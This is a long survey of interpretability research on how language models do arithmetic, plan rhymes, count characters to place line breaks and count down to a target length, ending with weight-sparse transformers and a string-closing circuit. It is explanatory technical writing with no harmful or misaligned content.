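The circles may make addition more reliable. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations and tried adding along it. Although the fit was nearly perfect (R² = 0.997), fewer than 20% of sums below 100 were correct, compared with over 80% for the model itself. Small errors can change the answer when neighbouring numbers are close together on the line.

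They also help explain GPT-J's mistakes, more than 70% of which were off by exactly 10. These errors are more likely to come from the final step than from a failure to carry. The model's logits often repeat with period 10, so they are also high for answers 10 above and below the right one. Failure to carry is a less likely cause because answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common on sums that require a carry.

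### A collection of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, and concluded that they use no single algorithm for arithmetic. Each important neuron activates when a simple rule holds, such as "the first number is even" or "the result is between 150 and 180". Many neurons also raise the logits of the answers that fit their rule. For 226 − 68, each rule that applies adds a little to the logit of 158, and the contributions add up.

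In Llama3-8B, the circuit had a faithfulness, which compares the correct answer's logit with the highest logit, of 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late MLP layer were enough for high faithfulness. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to at least one rule, although it required only a 60% overlap between a neuron's activity and the rule.

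Accuracy was about 95% before ablation. Ablating all neurons for one rule lowered it by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Ablating neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy much further. This shows that the rules matter together, but the list of rules may be incomplete. Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of rule by looking at activation patterns, and they may have missed patterns that are less natural to people.

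### One process or two

The two accounts differ on whether to call the method an algorithm, but much of their evidence is compatible. The helix describes how the model represents numbers, and the heuristics describe what individual neurons do with them. For example, a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a heuristic, but its activity is also a wave with period 10. Ameisen and colleagues found features in Haiku that calculate at high and low precision, which is evidence for both accounts. They also found features for sums that start with particular digits, which waves don't describe well.

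Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, connected the accounts more closely. In one MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, that fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Ablating these neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Ablating the rest of the layer instead left accuracy at 86%.

Each neuron writes a vector in the plane of its group's circle, with a length that depends on the two numbers. The vectors in a group add up to a vector that points to the sum's position on the circle, so the group performs modular addition even though each neuron alone looks like a heuristic. For 18 + 4, the period-5 and period-10 groups both point to 2, because the sum is 22.

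This partly fills the gap in Kantamneni and Tegmark's third step. Llama's MLP neurons multiply two readings of the residual stream, so they can combine a and b directly. In questions about dates and times, about 17 of the 28 neurons had one reading that depended mainly on one number and a second that depended mainly on the other. In plain addition, both readings depended on both numbers, so the exact calculation is harder to follow.

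The same neurons also help answer questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Llama calculates 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, although it represents the months on a circle and could in principle add modulo 12, as the small networks do. When Feucht and colleagues patched the sum from a month question into an ordinary addition problem, the model usually answered with the expected number, or with that number plus 100. Even when the model had answered the month question wrongly, the patched sum was correct 63% of the time. Many of the errors therefore arise in the conversion back to a month, which the researchers didn't analyse.

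The researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their normal size to change the model's answer by steering. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the summary of the study by the interpretability company Goodfire, acknowledges that the account is therefore incomplete. The 28 neurons also perform worst when both numbers are large, which suggests that some neurons with long periods are missing. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that describing addition as a single mechanism obscures several interacting ones. This view fits the evidence better than either "clock" or "bag of heuristics" alone.

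### Longer sums

A model that writes a long answer digit by digit also needs each carry before it has written the digits to the right, because it starts on the left. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in Qwen3-4B with sums of three ten-digit numbers.

In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds digits add up to 5, the tens digits to 14 and the units digits to 11. The tens and units together contribute 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51 hundreds, so the carry is 1 and the first digit of the answer is 6. Wen and colleagues found that the model's final-layer activity varies smoothly with this amount, as if the model estimated 1.51 and then rounded down. When the amount is close to a whole number, a small error in the estimate can change the carry and make the first digit wrong by one.

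Good representations of numbers may not be enough for a model to add longer numbers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that improving these representations in a small Llama model didn't produce a general method for addition, and accuracy still collapsed when the numbers had more digits than those in the training data.

### Recognising that a text calls for addition

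All these accounts begin after the model has, in effect, selected addition. The plus sign in "calc: 36+59=" makes that selection easy, but the *Polymer* citation has no such cue. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how the model recognises that it needs to add in such different texts.

The question is difficult to answer with Ameisen and colleagues' method, which takes the attention patterns as given. They also deliberately left features for "this is a math problem" out of their simplified diagrams, considering them necessary but uninteresting. These features are probably part of how the model recognises an addition problem.

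## Planning a rhyme: attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes in at least some poems. Although the model writes one token at a time, in these poems it chooses the rhyming word first and then writes a line that leads to it. They had expected it to improvise, writing most of a line before looking for a word that rhymes.

The evidence starts from an attribution graph, the kind of diagram also used for 36 + 59. The graph describes a modified copy of Haiku, so its value as evidence about Haiku depends on what the modified copy leaves out.

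### How researchers build an attribution graph

**Replacing the MLPs.** The network that Ameisen and colleagues train to imitate the model's MLPs is called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer, becomes active if its input exceeds a threshold, and adds to the imitated MLP output at that layer and every later one:

feature activity in layer l = threshold(E_l x_l)

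imitated MLP output in layer m = sum over l ≤ m of D_lm × (feature activity in layer l)

Here x_l is the residual stream at layer l, and E_l and D_lm are matrices that the transcoder learns. Training favours accurate imitation and penalises feature activity, so only about 235 of the 30 million features in Haiku's transcoder are active at a token on average.

The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs. In tests on a smaller, 18-layer model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of prompts, excluding the easiest ones. Even a perfect match wouldn't prove that the two models use the same method. For example, the original may strengthen an idea gradually over several layers, while the transcoder does so in one step. The graph is then shorter and easier to read, but it doesn't show any interaction between those layers.

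To correct the copy's errors on the prompt under study, the researchers add the difference between the real and imitated MLP outputs at every layer and position. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original, but only on that prompt. Each correction appears in the graph as an error node, which influences other nodes but has no inputs and can't be interpreted. When Haiku received a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes over the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led Haiku to refuse.

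**Fixing the attention.** The copy takes its attention patterns from the original run and holds them constant, along with the scaling that normalises the residual stream. One feature's direct influence on another is then a simple product:

influence of s on t = activity of s × weight from s to t

A feature with an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to another feature adds 1.5 to that feature's input. A feature's total input is the sum of such contributions, so the researchers can draw each one as a separate arrow.

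As with addition, this step leaves out why the attention heads attend to the tokens they do. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that a head found it by matching the two occurrences of "Aunt". For induction, attribution graphs therefore explain less than the older analysis of two-layer models. On a multiple-choice question, the graph likewise traces the answer "B" to option B without showing how Haiku identified that option as correct.

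Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. The researchers prune it by estimating each node's total influence on the output, through all paths, and deleting the nodes with the least influence. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. The pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. It also shows only active features, so it omits any feature that matters because something else kept it inactive.

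**Grouping.** Finally, the researchers sort the remaining features by hand into groups with similar roles, partly because features are often narrower than the concepts people care about. For instance, Haiku completed twelve test prompts with "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve. Grouping makes a graph readable, but it depends on judgement and loses detail. Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how much of the model's behaviour the simplified diagrams explain.

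### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". If it had improvised, features for the sound and for the meaning would have come together just before the last word. The graph showed a different route:

1. Features active at "it" activate features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et".
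2. On the line break, before the second line starts, these activate features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit".
3. At the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features activate other features that promote "rabbit" as the next token.

A second graph, for the word "like", showed that the plan also affected the middle of the line. The same "rabbit" features activated a group of comparison features, which are usually active just before phrases such as "like a". Haiku seems to have written "like a starving" because those words lead naturally to "rabbit".

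The researchers tested this account by steering the real model, which means adding or suppressing features while it runs. They suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green" found in another poem. They tried this at each position in turn, and the last word changed only when they did it at the line break.

Suppressing "rabbit" alone also changed the words before the rhyme. Instead of "like", Haiku wrote a transition that suited "habit", and the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". When Haiku generated the whole line again, 500 times for each experiment, the line's structure changed to fit the new ending.

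In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting either "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position made Haiku end its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" injected, "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". In a poem about rain, injecting "rabbit" produced a line ending in "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

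Because neither "green" nor "rabbit" rhymes with "light", the 70% figure measures how strongly a word at the line break can direct the next line, not how often Haiku makes such plans on its own.

This is mainly a level-two explanation of one couplet. It identifies the planned words and their effects, but because the graph holds attention patterns fixed, it doesn't explain why heads later in the line fetch information from the line break. It also doesn't show how Haiku detects that the line is about to end.

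### What the steering tests can prove

Some steering results agree with the graph automatically. Suppose researchers suppress the "rabbit" features across layers 1 to 10 and look at a comparison feature in layer 8. Within those ten layers, they hold the MLP outputs at their original values, apart from the change they are making. Ameisen and colleagues also keep the attention patterns fixed in these experiments. The input to the comparison feature must then change by exactly the amount predicted from the arrow in the graph, because both come from the same weights. The two would agree even if the real MLPs did something quite different.

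After layer 10, Haiku's own MLPs respond to the change, so the prediction can fail. Mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm the predicted effect. A chain of several arrows may also exist in the replacement model but not in Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues therefore consider changes in Haiku's actual output the most important evidence.

The poem experiments do well by this standard because they measured the words Haiku wrote. The test of different positions is especially informative because if the "green" feature simply pushed the model to say "green", it should have worked best just before the last word, but it had no effect there.

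The tests are less informative about individual arrows, because the researchers usually steered whole groups of features. They also generally chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes to the corrected copy and the real model, then compared how each responded. One layer later, the two had changed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The differences grew considerably over more layers, so long chains of arrows are less reliable than short ones.

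Lindsey and colleagues report that they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder had no features for the planned words in the other half, or Haiku doesn't always plan. Across all kinds of prompts, their graphs gave satisfying insight about a quarter of the time. The published cases come from these successes, and the researchers say they describe only a small fraction of the mechanism even in those.

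### A check against a known circuit

Researchers can also test the method on a behaviour already explained by other means. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11.

In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found that specific MLP neurons work together on this task by lowering the logits of years before the starting year and raising those of later years. The circuit makes a good benchmark because it relies heavily on MLPs, which transcoders imitate. It also held up much better than the indirect-object circuit when uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for each circuit's worst failures.

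Goodfire trained a transcoder with about 590,000 features and built a graph for the 1711 prompt. The researchers then varied the starting year and measured how each influential feature affected the logit of every possible end year. The results matched the earlier circuit only in part:

- Several features promoted large numbers. One raised end years above about 15 and lowered those below, which suits a war that began in 1711. But some of the most influential features did much the same whatever the starting year, so on their own they couldn't compare two years. One promoted 62 even when the war had begun in 1790.
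- Other features were very narrow. One was active only for starting years from 6 to 14, and another only for 11. They look more like entries in a lookup table than the neurons in the original circuit.
- One influential feature favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task needs.
- Some features had no obvious counterpart in the original circuit. After an odd starting year, one promoted even end years. In ordinary text, it responded just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "right or wrong".

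The transcoder found relevant features without the laborious experiments used to find the original circuit, but the resulting account of the same behaviour was messier. It's unclear how much of this is due to the transcoder, because Goodfire selected the features using a single prompt, while the original study combined many, and averaging might have removed the irrelevant ones. Goodfire also examined each feature's direct effect on the logits in isolation and did not steer any features, so the study can't show which ones GPT-2 small depends on.

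Researchers from Anthropic, Goodfire and three other organisations have since collaborated on further replications and extensions, which they describe on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research.

### Rhyme planning in open models

Only Anthropic can run these experiments on Haiku, because it hasn't released the model's weights. Other researchers have therefore looked for planning in open models, with mixed results.

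Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. The model must have an internal representation that causes it to produce a particular word or concept later (forward planning). That representation must also cause the model to write words that prepare for that word or concept (backward planning). Reading a future word from a model's activity is not enough to show planning, because the model may not use that information.

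#### Small models mostly improvise

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot prompt to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". A feature counted as part of a plan only if it promoted a future word and suppressing it early changed the next word, changed at least one word on the way to the planned word, and removed the planned word. No feature met all these criteria, and those that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last step, where features for sounds combined with features for compulsion, as in "had to grab".

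Gemma-2-2B apparently doesn't plan ahead for this rhyme, but it did in some programming tasks. When it wrote code to sort a list of pairs by their second element, it put a comma after the list's name because it was already representing the "1" that would specify that element several tokens later. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead.

Jacopin (*Planning or Improvisation?*, 2026) tried to repeat the position test used on Haiku on four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Steering worked only at the end of the prompt, next to the rhyming word, and was strong enough to change the text in only two of seven set-ups. Random directions also had their largest effect at the end of the prompt, so a peak there isn't evidence of planning. Haiku's peak came several words earlier, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

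When Jacopin steered at the line break and let the models write the whole line, the injected word usually came out immediately. In one set of 720 lines, it was the first word of 703, and the rhyme didn't change. Jacopin had chosen features by the words they promote, which favours features that act just before the output and could miss a plan. Another experiment, which didn't use features, replaced the entire residual stream at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. This produced the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin treats these results as a limit on where the Haiku finding applies, not a refutation.

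#### Choosing the rhyme without preparing for it

Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They first tested planning one word ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model usually chose correctly, and its features for "accountant" activated features for saying "an". Suppressing the "accountant" features made "an" less likely. In examples that a model had got wrong, strengthening such features made "an" more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models.

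In couplets, by contrast, the larger Qwen models wrote most of the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, features for "near the end of a line" caused attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for that sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. They normally rhymed only about 60% of the time.

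To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and the steered lines and had the model supply it while steering towards the new rhyme. The model was about equally likely to produce that rhyme for both sets of lines, so the earlier words in the steered lines didn't seem to lead up to it. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for the last word became active a few words early, as with "night" before "in the night". The larger models may therefore plan short phrases, even if they don't plan whole lines.

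Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activity over many first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference at a single token. Doing this at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. It also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. Gemma2 9B normally continued one poem with "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards "-ight" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

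Maar and colleagues tested backward planning by deleting the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then letting the model fill in the missing word. All the models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal and occurs even in models with a billion parameters.

The disagreement with Hanna and Ameisen may come partly from differences between the tests. With the first line gone, even a weak hint in the second line can affect the result, and a set phrase such as "in the night" would be enough. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it chose the last word, which may have hidden such hints. Steering at the last word of the first line is also a problem because it may only change which word the model later looks back at to find a rhyme. A plan like Haiku's should appear at the line break, where Maar and colleagues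 found a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

#### Does planning grow with scale?

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions in three families of models. They first trained simple classifiers to read the upcoming rhyme from a model's activity. At the line break, the rhyme was generally easier to read in larger models, and the signal was clear in the largest model of each family.

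They then tested whether the models use this information, by patching one position from a prompt with a different rhyme and counting how often the second line took on that rhyme:

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

These figures come from replacing the activity in all layers at once. Only Gemma-3-27B clearly used the information at the line break. When the researchers replaced one layer at a time, the last word mattered in that model's early layers, but from around layer 30 the line break mattered instead. Replacing the most effective single layer changed the rhyme in 63% of lines.

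Ma and Rui traced this transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, three of which attend almost exclusively from the line break to the last word. Changing only the information these heads carry between the two positions changed the rhyme in 57% of lines, which is 90% of the single-layer effect. Making the same change to random sets of heads had no effect. These results come from five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

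Of these models, Gemma-3-27B matches Haiku most closely, but only partly. The experiment shows that a rhyming sound at the line break affects the next line, but not that Gemma has already chosen candidate words such as "rabbit" and "habit".

Scale seems to help models plan, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. Larger Qwen-3 models are better at choosing "an" in preparation for "accountant". Yet Llama-3.1-70B hardly uses the rhyme at its line break, while Gemma-3-27B relies on it heavily with less than half as many parameters. Ma and Rui don't know whether Gemma's architecture or its training explains the difference. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on models to plan, because it always supplies the correct preceding words. A model that fails to prepare for "accountant" is still given "an" before it has to predict the noun. Hanna and Ameisen expect more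 pressure to plan when a model trains on text it has written itself, as in some forms of reinforcement learning, because a badly prepared line then makes the next word harder to choose.

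## Deciding when to break a line: counting characters in a language model

Claude 3.5 Haiku also looks ahead when predicting line breaks. Many of the texts that language models train on, such as source code, email archives and court rulings, have lines of limited width. To continue such a text, a model must predict a line break whenever the next word won't fit. A person can see how much space remains, but a model receives only a list of tokens, without the number of characters in each one and usually without the line width.

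In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Haiku does this. They removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku was predicting the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

One of their prompts has a line width of 50 characters. Its unfinished last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42 characters, which leaves 8. The next word is "aluminum" with a full stop, which takes 10 characters including the space before it, so Haiku breaks the line. If the prompt asks for element 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which takes 4 characters including the space, so it goes on the same line.

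An attribution graph for the first prompt contained features for the position in the line, the line width, the space left and the planned word. The researchers then worked out how Haiku calculates and compares these quantities.

### Adding up token lengths

Haiku's embedding matrix gives short and long tokens systematically different starting vectors. Five attention heads in the first layer use this information to make a rough count. For the first few tokens of a line, each head attends only to the previous line break. It then spreads its attention over the most recent tokens, so the attention that remains on the line break shows roughly how many tokens the line has. A token has about four characters on average, so the head in effect estimates

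characters so far ≈ 4 × number of tokens + a correction for unusually long or short tokens

For example, a head might attend only to the line break for the first 4 tokens of a line, and can then spread its attention over the next 8. At about 4 characters per token, it signals about 16 characters while it attends to the line break. Once the line break gets no attention, the line must have at least 12 tokens, so the head signals about 48 characters. The heads switch at different points, and the sum of their outputs covers the whole line.

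The five heads' combined estimate had an R² of 0.93, which rose to 0.97 with 11 heads from the first two layers. A classifier that read the count after the second layer was still typically off by about 5 characters. An error of this size could change the decision about "aluminum", which is only 2 characters too long. The estimate became more precise over the next few layers.

### Why the count lies on a curve

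Ten features respond to the character count, each over a range of positions. At "called", two of them are active, one covering roughly 35–55 characters and the other 45–65. Their relative strengths narrow down the position, though neither feature stands for exactly 42.

Gurnee and colleagues also averaged the residual stream for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages form a continuous, twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. Researchers call such a curve a feature manifold. Position along the curve represents the value of a quantity, as it does on the helix that language models use for numbers in arithmetic.

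The model places character counts along a curve in six dimensions, which keeps the vectors at similar lengths and neighbouring counts reasonably distinct. Although a simple linear formula can estimate the count from the residual stream with an R² of 0.985, counts placed along a straight line would be hard to tell apart. With equal steps, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1, and the model's normalisation steps remove most differences in length. Smaller steps would make 41 and 42 too similar. Giving every count its own dimension would keep the counts distinct but use 150 dimensions.

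A curve also makes it possible to compare two counts. If the count i and the width k were single numbers, an attention score would be proportional to i × k, which keeps growing with i and has no peak near the end of the line. On a circle, the two numbers become angles, and the score is

(cos wi, sin wi) · (cos wk, sin wk) = cos(w(k − i))

where w is the angle per character. This is highest when the count equals the width. If the QK matrix first rotates one circle by an angle of wd, the score becomes cos(w(k − i − d)), which is highest when d characters are left. Haiku's curve is more complicated than a circle, but its attention heads use the same principle.

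The representations of two counts become less similar as the counts move apart, but compression makes the similarity rise again slightly at larger distances. A simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its near neighbours and repelled the rest, reproduced these ripples. The ripples therefore need not serve a function, and the softmax in the attention heads suppresses the weak false matches they cause.

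### Comparing the count with the width

At each line break, Haiku represents the length of the line that just ended as a position on a second curve. Attention heads that the researchers call boundary heads compare the two curves. In the residual stream, the vectors for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues found that a boundary head's QK matrix raises this maximum to almost 1 and matches each count with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the line break when the current line is nearly full. Because the match depends on the difference between count and width, the same head works for many widths. A random head in the same layer showed almost none of this pattern.

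One boundary head gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left, so it can't measure the remaining space by itself. Haiku uses sets of about three heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the relevant distances. After finding the first head, the researchers correctly predicted that others must exist.

Later layers compare the space left, r, with the length of the likely next word, w. Near the end of the network, r and w are represented along almost perpendicular directions, like the two axes of a graph, so a single linear formula can identify when w is greater than r. If r is 8, then w − r is 10 − 8 = 2 for "aluminum", so the line should break, and 4 − 8 = −4 for "tin", which fits.

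In 91% of comparisons on real text, a formula of this kind ranked a place that needed a line break above one that didn't. Some errors arose because Haiku had predicted the wrong next word. The most influential feature in the attribution graph activates when the next word is too long to fit on the line. It raises the logit of the line break and lowers that of "aluminum".

### Changing the count and creating illusions

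To test whether Haiku uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the dimensions that contain it. This raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. They also replaced the average vector for 42 characters with the average for other counts, which changed whether Haiku broke the line before "aluminum". Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change this. Similar experiments on the space left on the line, which Haiku represents in two dimensions, also changed its line breaks.

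The researchers also used the mechanism to find inputs that would disrupt it. They noticed that some counting heads, which normally attend from one line break to the previous one, sometimes attend to "@@" instead. Files that record changes to code use "@@" as a separator, and a line count might sensibly start there. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line lengths, these heads attended to it, and the insertion disrupted Haiku's prediction of a line break. They compare this to a visual illusion in which a misleading cue changes how long a line looks.

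They then tried inserting 180 different pairs of characters. Haiku had given the line break a probability of 0.79 before any insertion, and the line break usually remained the top prediction afterward. The few pairs that substantially disrupted this prediction were mostly from code, such as ">>" and "||". Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to have larger effects. An inserted "@@" would be hard to think of without knowing the mechanism, unlike the repeated-name prompts for GPT-2 small.

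### Separate features or one curve

The ten count features correctly describe the curve. Gurnee and colleagues reconstructed it closely from the features' activity alone, with slight kinks near each feature. But an attribution graph breaks the rotation into many separate influences. One arrow might start from "the previous line had 40–60 characters" and another from "this line has 35–50", and both lead to a feature for the approaching boundary. At other widths, different features do the same job. The graph doesn't show that all these arrows belong to one operation, and the researchers call this needless detail a "complexity tax".

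Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activity into features (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*). A small group of features can describe a whole curve together, or each feature can cover one stretch of it. The autoencoders often mixed the two approaches and had many redundant features. This may explain why steering a single feature often works poorly, since it can push the activity off the curve instead of along it. Haiku's character-count features are relatively orderly, in that feature sets of different sizes divided the curve in similar ways.

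Even so, the researchers needed the features to find the curve. They first tried patching and training classifiers without the features, but made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for. For example, they hadn't expected Haiku to represent the line width only at line breaks.

### How complete the account is

This is one of the fullest accounts of a natural behaviour in a production model. It runs from the embedding matrix to the line-break logit and covers many texts and widths. It also uses the weights to explain why the counting and boundary heads attend where they do, which an ordinary attribution graph leaves out. It comes close to level three for those heads.

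The explanation still has gaps at several steps. Gurnee and colleagues ignored the MLPs when studying the count, because the attention heads affected it four times as much. They don't know how Haiku combines the lengths of earlier lines into one width. It might use the longest line or an average that favours recent ones. They also didn't study texts whose width changes, words of several tokens, or cases where the likely next words have different lengths. Their only evidence for how Haiku chooses "aluminum" is the attribution graph. They tested the steps separately, so they have no overall score for how much of the behaviour the explanation reproduces.

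Experiments on Llama-3.1-8B also suggest that the curve is only part of the mechanism. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a similar curve in this model. Ablating the three dimensions that contain it made the model much worse at placing line breaks, while ablating three random dimensions had little effect. They then trained the model to bring its representation of character counts closer to an ideal helix, without using the correct line breaks as training targets. Its average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks. But when they patched only the improved helix into the original model, the error was still 12.9, so the training must also have changed something outside the helix.

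### Similar curves in other models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same behaviour in five families of open models. GPT-2 models predicted only 12–20% of line breaks correctly. Pythia-410m predicted 64%, although it is smaller than the largest GPT-2, so training data probably matters more than size. The more accurate models had smooth count curves, usually in somewhat later layers than in Haiku. This evidence is correlational, because T-Tech didn't test whether the models use the curves.

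Other quantities don't always form such a simple curve. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) examined three open models and found a simple one-dimensional pattern for the columns of a table. Indentation in code needed two or three dimensions, and the size of numbers in ordinary text formed no orderly curve. The depth of nested brackets also seemed to fit one dimension, but in one model the average vectors for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, so that dimension may mainly separate depth 0 from the rest.

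### Countdown heads

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found a related mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, described in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*. They gave the model requests such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". To find where the model represents the target length, they copied the activity at "-word" from a request for a shorter sentence into a request for a longer one. The model then tended to produce the final word early. Copying worked at layers from about 4 to 18 but had little effect at later layers, so the length must reach later tokens by layer 18.

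In that layer, only three attention heads carried a noticeable amount of information from "-word" to the sentence. One was most active early in the sentence, one in the middle and one near the end. Their combined output grew as the sentence neared the target, so the researchers called them countdown heads.

The model can also infer a target length. Dunefsky and colleagues gave it two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters and had it predict where a third would end. They then replaced the activity at the closing marks of the first two strings with activity from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. The closing marks therefore play the same role as line breaks in Haiku. In the countdown heads, the target length and the current position also lie on two aligned curves, with similar ripples.

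To find other uses of these heads, the researchers averaged layer 18's attention output at a fixed distance from the end of a sentence and subtracted its average elsewhere. They searched 10,000 text samples for places where the model's activity matched this pattern. Matches occurred near the ends of DNA sequences, cells in text tables and tweets quoted in news articles. A search of chat conversations also found haikus and sequences of coin tosses. A language model summarised the matches, and the researchers picked the interesting ones.

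The evidence is strongest for the sentences and random strings, where patching the stored length changed the output. Even in those cases, the researchers identified the three heads by the size of their outputs, not by ablating them. For tweets and tables, the only evidence is the matching activity, which doesn't show that the heads help decide where the text ends.

Steering could provide a stronger test. *How Much is Left?* (2026) used a linear formula to estimate how many tokens remained in a model's answer, and steering Llama-3.1-8B along the same direction made its answers to maths problems longer or shorter. A similar experiment on the countdown heads could show whether they also control the length of a tweet or a table cell.

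## Networks trained to have few connections

Most of the networks discussed so far were not designed to be explained. Researchers can instead train a network so that its mechanisms stay simple. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing nearly all of a transformer's weights to be zero.

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, every MLP neuron can read from and write to every entry of the residual stream (Gao and colleagues call these entries channels). The model can therefore spread one concept over hundreds of channels and use one neuron for many unrelated purposes. A model whose neurons have only a few connections is much less able to do either.

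### Training and pruning

The models had roughly the design of GPT-2 and learned to predict Python code. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with a dense network and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

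Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, and looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each task. A node in these circuits is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is one nonzero weight. These nodes are much smaller than the attention heads in the indirect-object circuit.

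The search learns which nodes to delete by trading off the number of nodes left against the task loss. A deleted node stays fixed at its average over the training data. The standard target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation.

### Closing a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must also close with one, and likewise for single marks. In the code `print('hello`, the model therefore has to predict `')` and not `")`. The tokens `('` and `("` each count as one token. The circuit works as follows:

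1. In the first MLP layer, two neurons read the embedding of the opening token. One detects a quotation mark of either type. The other identifies the type, with a positive output for `("` and a negative one for `('`.
2. In layer 10, one attention head uses the detector as its key. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so it attends to the opening mark.
3. The same head uses the type as its value and copies it to the last token. A positive value raises the logit of `")`, and a negative one raises the logit of `')`.

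Let d_j be the detector's value at position j, t_j the type's value there, and q the constant query. The head computes

A_j = softmax over j of (q × d_j)

output at the last token = sum over j of A_j t_j

For example, suppose d is 1 and t is −1 at `('`, and both are 0 everywhere else. If q is large, nearly all the attention goes to `('` and the output is close to −1, so the model closes the string with a single quote.

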